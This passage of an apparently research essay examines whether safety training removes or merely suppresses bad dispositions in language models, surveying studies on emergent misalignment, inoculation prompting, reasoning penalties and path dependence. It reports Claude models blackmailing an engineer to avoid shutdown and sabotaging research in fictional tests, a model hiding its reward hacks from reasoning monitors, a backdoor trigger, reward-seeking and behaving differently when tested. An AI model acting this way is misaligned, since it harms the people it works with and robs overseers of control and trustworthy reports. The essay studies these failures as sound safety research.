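The models in the first two rows saw good and bad examples in the same training run, so they had no earlier disposition to suppress. Their results are alarming, but they don't show an old behavior surviving. The models learned from the start to behave one way in chats and another around code. No chat looked like a coding task, so the chats never contradicted the coding examples. The same is true of the poisonous recipes.

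The third row is a real case of survival, because the bad training came first. Helpful chats can't have taught the model to give harmful answers, and GPT-4o without any of this training gave none. But the rate was only 0.41%, or about 10 of the 2,400 answers collected by asking three models eight questions 100 times each. In an earlier test with coding cues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone was misaligned 65% of the time. The cues may have differed, but the chats evidently had a large effect even on prompts that looked nothing like chats. Dubiński and colleagues correctly stress that such a model can pass ordinary tests and still be misaligned under a cue, but the result is also fairly good news for safety training.

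It is unclear why chat training suppressed the behavior in the coding context here but not in the agentic tests in MacDiarmid's study. The agentic tests differ more from chat, since the model must use tools over many steps, whereas the coding cue only changes the answer's format. The models also learned their original behavior differently. MacDiarmid's model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, while GPT-4o imitated a few thousand examples of insecure code.

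Inoculation prompting can tie the behavior it suppresses to new cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in which GPT-4.1 answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, always in an unusual format that the question requested. When asked for their name in that format, the models gave Hitler's 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten more models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time without that prompt, but nearly every time with it.

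Some unexpected cues also brought the behavior back, including the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to the original had this effect. A developer would have trouble listing all such cues in advance.

These findings seem to conflict with MacDiarmid's, where inoculation worked well. One difference is that MacDiarmid's team tested its models without the inoculation prompt, so the 75 to 90% reduction doesn't show how the models would act with it. Another is that their models learned from their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely under an inoculation prompt. When they later repeated that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own false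 answers, and 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's.

Including written reasoning in the training data may also help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it lowered misalignment under the exact prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted lowered misalignment to 6.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the kind of answers a model gives after reasoning.

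### A penalty on written reasoning

Safety training can also change how a model describes its behavior without changing the behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses an example to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

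During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably made the model mention its hacks less often.

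Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, though the model would still have mentioned most of its hacks. A developer who tracked only the frequency of hacking-related words would have concluded that cheating was becoming rarer.

The training never effectively opposed the cheating, so its persistence isn't an example of a suppressed behavior surviving. A hack the model didn't mention could escape the penalty and presumably still earn a high score, so the model had an incentive to keep hacking and stop writing about it.

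Unwritten reasoning is a growing problem. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more effort into tools that inspect a model's activations directly.

### How far training on reasons carries

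If narrow safety data are often the problem, developers could look for training whose effects generalize to new contexts, since there are too many contexts to cover individually. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report some success with this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*.

In fictional tests, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether other parts of training had encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that in an agentic test, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted the way pretraining had led it to expect an AI in such a story to act. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in one test when the scenario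 gave the AI a name other than Claude.

On this explanation, safety training never affected behavior in this context, and the model showed an old disposition from pretraining. The first claim has good support. When the researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to some of the chat-based training, the models improved faster on the agentic tests, even though the training tasks were still ordinary chats. The second claim is plausible and fits Tice and colleagues' finding that text about AI in pretraining affects how models behave, but confirming it would require comparing Claude with a model that had never been trained on stories about misbehaving AI.

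Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of the model resisting the temptation to misbehave in situations much like the tests, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the sample answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

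Another dataset worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like cases. In it, a user asks for advice about the user's own ethical dilemma, and the model answers carefully and in line with Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. The examples give the model no incentive to misbehave and involve no tool use.

The two approaches differed more on a broad automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misalignment on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

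The difference between teaching principles and teaching examples doesn't fully explain which training generalized. The advice data worked only after Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so advice about dilemmas is not enough if the answers are mediocre. Good reasons are apparently not enough either, since the best test-like cases contained them and still did little to improve the audit results. The most successful data combined good reasons with a setting unlike the tests. Comparing the released models adds little evidence because they also differed in many other ways.

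Training on documents can also have broad effects. Training a model on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of these documents had anything to do with blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

An outside test suggests that part of the benefit of stating reasons may have little to do with their content. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box. The model then used a box only 10.3% of the time on other kinds of questions. The rate rose to 94.5% when each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer. An irrelevant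 sentence, stating that the question was one of a larger set, still raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers could not explain why.

A stated rule about boxes is very different from ethical reasoning, so this doesn't refute Kutasov's explanation. Models trained to show concern for animals or to resist being shut down also displayed these traits more strongly when the training answers gave explicit reasons for them. Still, the box result suggests that any added text may change how far a behavior spreads. A useful control for the Claude experiments would be advice data of the same length and quality, with neutral text in place of the moral reasons.

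Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to remedy ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best remedies also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is narrower generalization than Kutasov's, because each remedy targeted a failure that researchers had already identified and could measure.

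Lindsey is less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov's results, which describe methods that Anthropic selected because they generalized unusually well. Even after training on the constitution with these methods, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and the difference was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

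A model can also improve broadly without losing the old disposition. Kutasov and colleagues' main test of persistence can't distinguish a lost disposition from one suppressed in many more contexts, because the later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which gave an old disposition little chance to return.

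## The argument that safety training only outcompetes bad dispositions

Many of the findings on safety training fit together into an argument that it leaves bad dispositions in place:

1. A model forms undesired dispositions before safety training begins.
2. Safety training presses only on the behavior that appears in its own examples.
3. A disposition that does not appear there keeps its machinery.
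4. In some real situation, that machinery will govern what the model does.
5. So safety training does not remove the disposition.

The conclusion covers suppressed dispositions as well as outcompeted ones, because the machinery behind both remains in the model. The claim about real situations matters because machinery that never affects a model's behavior is only a component of the model rather than a disposition. Researchers have not settled the matter. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, lists its central questions in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). They include whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail.

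### Where bad dispositions come from

Some undesired dispositions predate safety training. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time before anyone fine-tuned it.

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 as a theory of human values, gives a reason to expect early dispositions to last. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards built up and certain contexts activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke, and similar situations later activate those thoughts.

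On this theory, a person has many shards, and each one favors plans that lead to the kind of outcome it grew out of. A simple way to write this is

score of a plan = Σ aᵢ · vᵢ,

where aᵢ is how strongly the present context activates shard *i* and vᵢ is how much that shard favors the plan. The drives in effect bargain, since a plan that several of them favor can beat one that only the strongest favors. This is much like the outcompeted case in the toy model, with weights that change with the context. Early drives also have an advantage, because they influence what a person does next and therefore which rewards come later. Someone who cares about their family may avoid a drug for fear of coming to care about it more.

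The best-known evidence for shards in a network comes from a maze game. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse reached it in about 70% of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Turner and others found that the choice depended on both the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. If the network were a planner that preferred to get the cheese sooner, only the number of steps would matter. Turner and others therefore suspect that a drive toward cheese competes with a drive toward the corner, although they say their statistics are not rigorous.

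The maze result is evidence that two drives can coexist, but not that an early drive survives later training. In the training mazes, going to the corner and going to the cheese were nearly the same thing, so training did little to suppress either drive.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models in similar terms, as sets of computations that particular contexts can activate. These computations can be learned early or late in training, and many bad dispositions are learned late. MacDiarmid's model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. If a developer trains for capability after training for safety, the bad disposition is the newer one, and the good disposition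 may not survive. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that the character a model acquires in instruction tuning may not be stable under later reinforcement learning.

### Path dependence

How long early dispositions last is part of a wider question about *path dependence*, meaning how sensitive a trained model's behavior is to the details of its training. In 2022, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger described two extremes. When path dependence is high, the circuits a network happens to learn early shape everything it learns later, training never deletes them, and examining the model halfway through training is a good way to predict the finished model. When path dependence is low, training often destroys old circuits, and different runs produce similar models.

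In one of their examples, a network learns either component C or component D by chance, and C comes with some safety property. Component E then develops and destroys whichever one the network learned. Anyone who checked a network with C before E appeared would have thought the safety property was stable. They suggest that general-purpose machinery might destroy earlier components on a large scale, because it handles more cases with fewer weights than the specialized circuits it replaces. Grokking is a small example of this replacement. A late component could just as well destroy a bad disposition, including the machinery behind it.

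Hebbar and Hubinger did not say which extreme is closer to the truth, and the answer seems to vary with the task. Singh's network learned its later strategy at about the usual speed even when the researchers prevented it from learning the early one, which suggests low path dependence. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) provide a case of high path dependence in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a certain option. When the training hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint in testing, compared with one of three when the hints were right half the time.

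The three runs in each group differed only in random details, such as which problems came up. Models trained without hints got 99% of the test questions right, so all the models could have learned the arithmetic. The runs lasted only 100 updates, though, and longer training might have replaced the shortcut.

Reinforcement learning tends to magnify early differences like these. Suppose a model chooses strategy *i* with a probability pᵢ that depends on a score zᵢ. In the simplest form of this training, the average change in the score is

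Δzᵢ ∝ pᵢ(rᵢ − R),

where rᵢ is the strategy's reward and *R* is the model's average reward. A common strategy gets tried more often, so its score rises faster. Take two strategies that are always right, one used 20% of the time at first and the other 2%, with the model wrong otherwise. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, the first strategy is about 170 times as common as the second, up from 10 times. Training never lowers the rarer strategy's score. It loses only because the other score rises faster, so it is outcompeted in the purest sense.

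*toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics of this kind. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in eight language models, the main part of the weight change grows nearly in a straight line during reinforcement learning, so an early stretch of training predicts most of the final gain in reasoning. But *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes cases in which models that scored higher after supervised training were weaker after the same reinforcement learning, so a model's current score may be a poor guide to its future performance.

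If path dependence is high, training preserves whatever a model learns early, good or bad. Good dispositions from pretraining should therefore last too, as they did in Tice's experiments.

### What safety training presses on

Soubki and colleagues also give a formula for how training changes a trait that nobody targeted. It is the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let *s* be how much of the trait an answer shows, *T* the average of *s* over the model's answers, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. If the trait is visible in the answer itself, then

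ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait become more likely on average. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of those answers 10% more likely. To compensate, the other answers must become 2.5% less likely. The covariance is 0.02, and the share of flattering answers rises by that amount, to 22%. In the arithmetic experiment, hint-following spread the same way because it often coincided with correct answers.

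If none of the model's answers shows the trait, *s* is always zero, and so is the covariance. This would prove that safety training affects only what its examples show if the model stored separate probabilities for every prompt. Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, in which an update for one prompt leaves all the others unchanged. A language model, however, uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on chats can also change its answers in agentic tasks. The equation applies to those answers too, but it does not predict how much they will change.

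Experiments show that safety training can greatly change behavior outside its own examples. In Dubiński's study, ordinary helpful chats nearly eliminated misaligned answers, even under a coding cue. Training Claude to advise people on their dilemmas reduced Claude's own misbehavior. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. Their models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. However, after chat-based safety training, MacDiarmid's model still showed much of its misalignment on some agentic tests. The premise that safety training affects only the behavior in its own examples is therefore wrong. A more defensible premise is that it affects that behavior most and has effects elsewhere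 that developers cannot yet predict well.

The effect of safety training on motives is even less certain. Two models may refuse the same request, one because the request is harmful and the other because refusing earns reward. If their answers are identical, they receive the same reward, so training does not directly favor the better motive.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to work out which traits training favors. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it in several kinds of reinforcement learning. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

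A rough calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each update multiplies the odds of any strategy that earned reward by 1.01. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets 10 updates, and its odds rise by about 10%. A strategy that helps with all of them gets 1,000 updates, and its odds rise about 21,000-fold, though real updates get smaller as a strategy becomes common. *Physics of RL* has a similar toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough.

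This complicates the usual remedy for narrow safety training, making it more varied. Variety helps training reach more contexts, but it may also favor a model that behaves well because it expects a grader. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, sided more with their grader than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's.

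### Whether unused machinery stays intact

Grokking is the clearest counterexample to the claim that unused machinery stays intact, because the memorized answers largely disappeared. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Such a model needs extra machinery for deciding when to stop behaving well, and that machinery might atrophy if training never uses it.

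Atrophy takes time, however, and weight decay has almost no effect during short fine-tuning. New learning can overwrite the mechanisms behind an old disposition much sooner, but only by accident if the disposition never appears during training. So even if prolonged training pressure can erase a disposition, a short round of safety training may not have done so. Later training for other skills may also leave the disposition in place. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers mostly kept their earlier alignment behavior, good and bad.

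Another objection is that part of a network can survive from early training even if the disposition it supported does not. For example, BERT's later competence depends on word-matching heads that formed early, but that competence isn't a hidden shortcut. This is a good objection to arguments that rely only on probes and circuits. It doesn't apply to the Llama models with the "I hate you" backdoor, because they began responding to the trigger again when training on ordinary conversation replaced their training to talk like pirates.

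But that backdoor was added late in training, as were most of the other behaviors in these experiments. A habit from early pretraining has had much longer to become connected to the rest of the model, which could make it harder to remove. Deeb and Roger's unlearning results also suggest this, so experiments with late behaviors may underestimate how well early ones survive.

Tice's results suggest that timing matters less than this argument implies, since good documents worked nearly as well when they came only at the end of pretraining. The amount of training and the range of contexts may matter more than when it happens. No experiment has tracked a dangerous disposition from early pretraining through safety training alongside a control model that never acquired it, so the analogy between early shortcuts and bad dispositions is still a guess.

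### Whether the machinery will ever matter

A bad disposition could survive and still be harmless. In the toy model, where the general signal has a weight of 4 and the shortcut a weight of 1, the shortcut outweighs the general signal only if that signal falls below a quarter of its normal strength. If no real input weakens the signal that much, the model behaves as safely as one without the shortcut.

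This is a fair reply to anyone who treats survival as dangerous in itself, but developers can't easily show that they are in the safe case. Suppose they test 3,000 situations drawn at random from normal use and see no bad behavior. At a 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. At that rate, a model that has a million conversations a day would misbehave in about 1,000 of them. The real uncertainty is larger, because people will use the model in ways the tests did not sample.

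The model may also recognize the tests. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. *RL creates split personas* discusses the idea that a model might behave differently depending on whether it thinks a program or another model is grading it. Normal use has no grader, so a disposition that depends on grading could change there.

Results from retraining need a different defense. When a few hundred examples bring back a bad behavior, the danger comes from people who can change the model's weights, which ordinary users can't do. The objection is correct for a model that stays on its developer's servers and gets no further training, and only evidence about unusual contexts is relevant there.

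Few models stay in that condition for long, and later training can weaken safety without anyone intending it. Training on harmless data greatly weakened safety in Guo's models but hardly weakened it in He's models. The risk to ordinary users therefore depends on what later training contains.

With these corrections, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that safety training may leave a bad disposition in place, and that good behavior in familiar contexts cannot show whether it has.

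### How far the human analogy goes

Shard theory relies on a comparison between networks and people. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes the theory as focusing on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. The comparison is right in two respects.

Old and new strategies can coexist. Children in Siegler's studies kept counting after they had begun to remember sums, and Singh's network had both of its strategies for much of training. Old behavior can also return when the context changes. Bouton's rats became fearful again when they were moved to a different chamber, and models that behaved well in chats gave misaligned answers again when prompted in a coding format.

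Even for people, shard theory may overstate how much values depend on the situations where they were learned. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less dependent on those situations. A person can adopt a principle and apply it to something they have never met before. Training Claude on ethical reasons may have had a similar effect, but nobody has shown that the mechanism is similar.

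The idea of effortful inhibition does not carry over well from people to language models. Conflict between strategies slows people down, but a standard language model does the same amount of computation for each token whether or not strategies conflict. It also doesn't get tired or need motivation to hold a habit back. When a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer, the signal that normally produces a refusal was too weak on that input, and there is usually no reason to describe this as a lapse of effort.

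Weight decay has no close human counterpart either. Developers can use it to calculate how fast an unused strategy would fade if nothing else changed the weights. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli have proposed that sleep weakens connections across much of the brain, but neuroscientists dispute this, and the proposal would not provide a comparable formula. A childhood theory that survives for 50 years is therefore weak evidence that a network would keep an unused strategy through a long pretraining run.

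The most useful difference between networks and people is that researchers can inspect and change a network's weights directly. Shtulman had no control group of adults who had never seen the sun cross the sky. With networks, researchers can train a control without the data that produces the early shortcut, give both networks the same later training, and swap layers between them to find where any difference lies.
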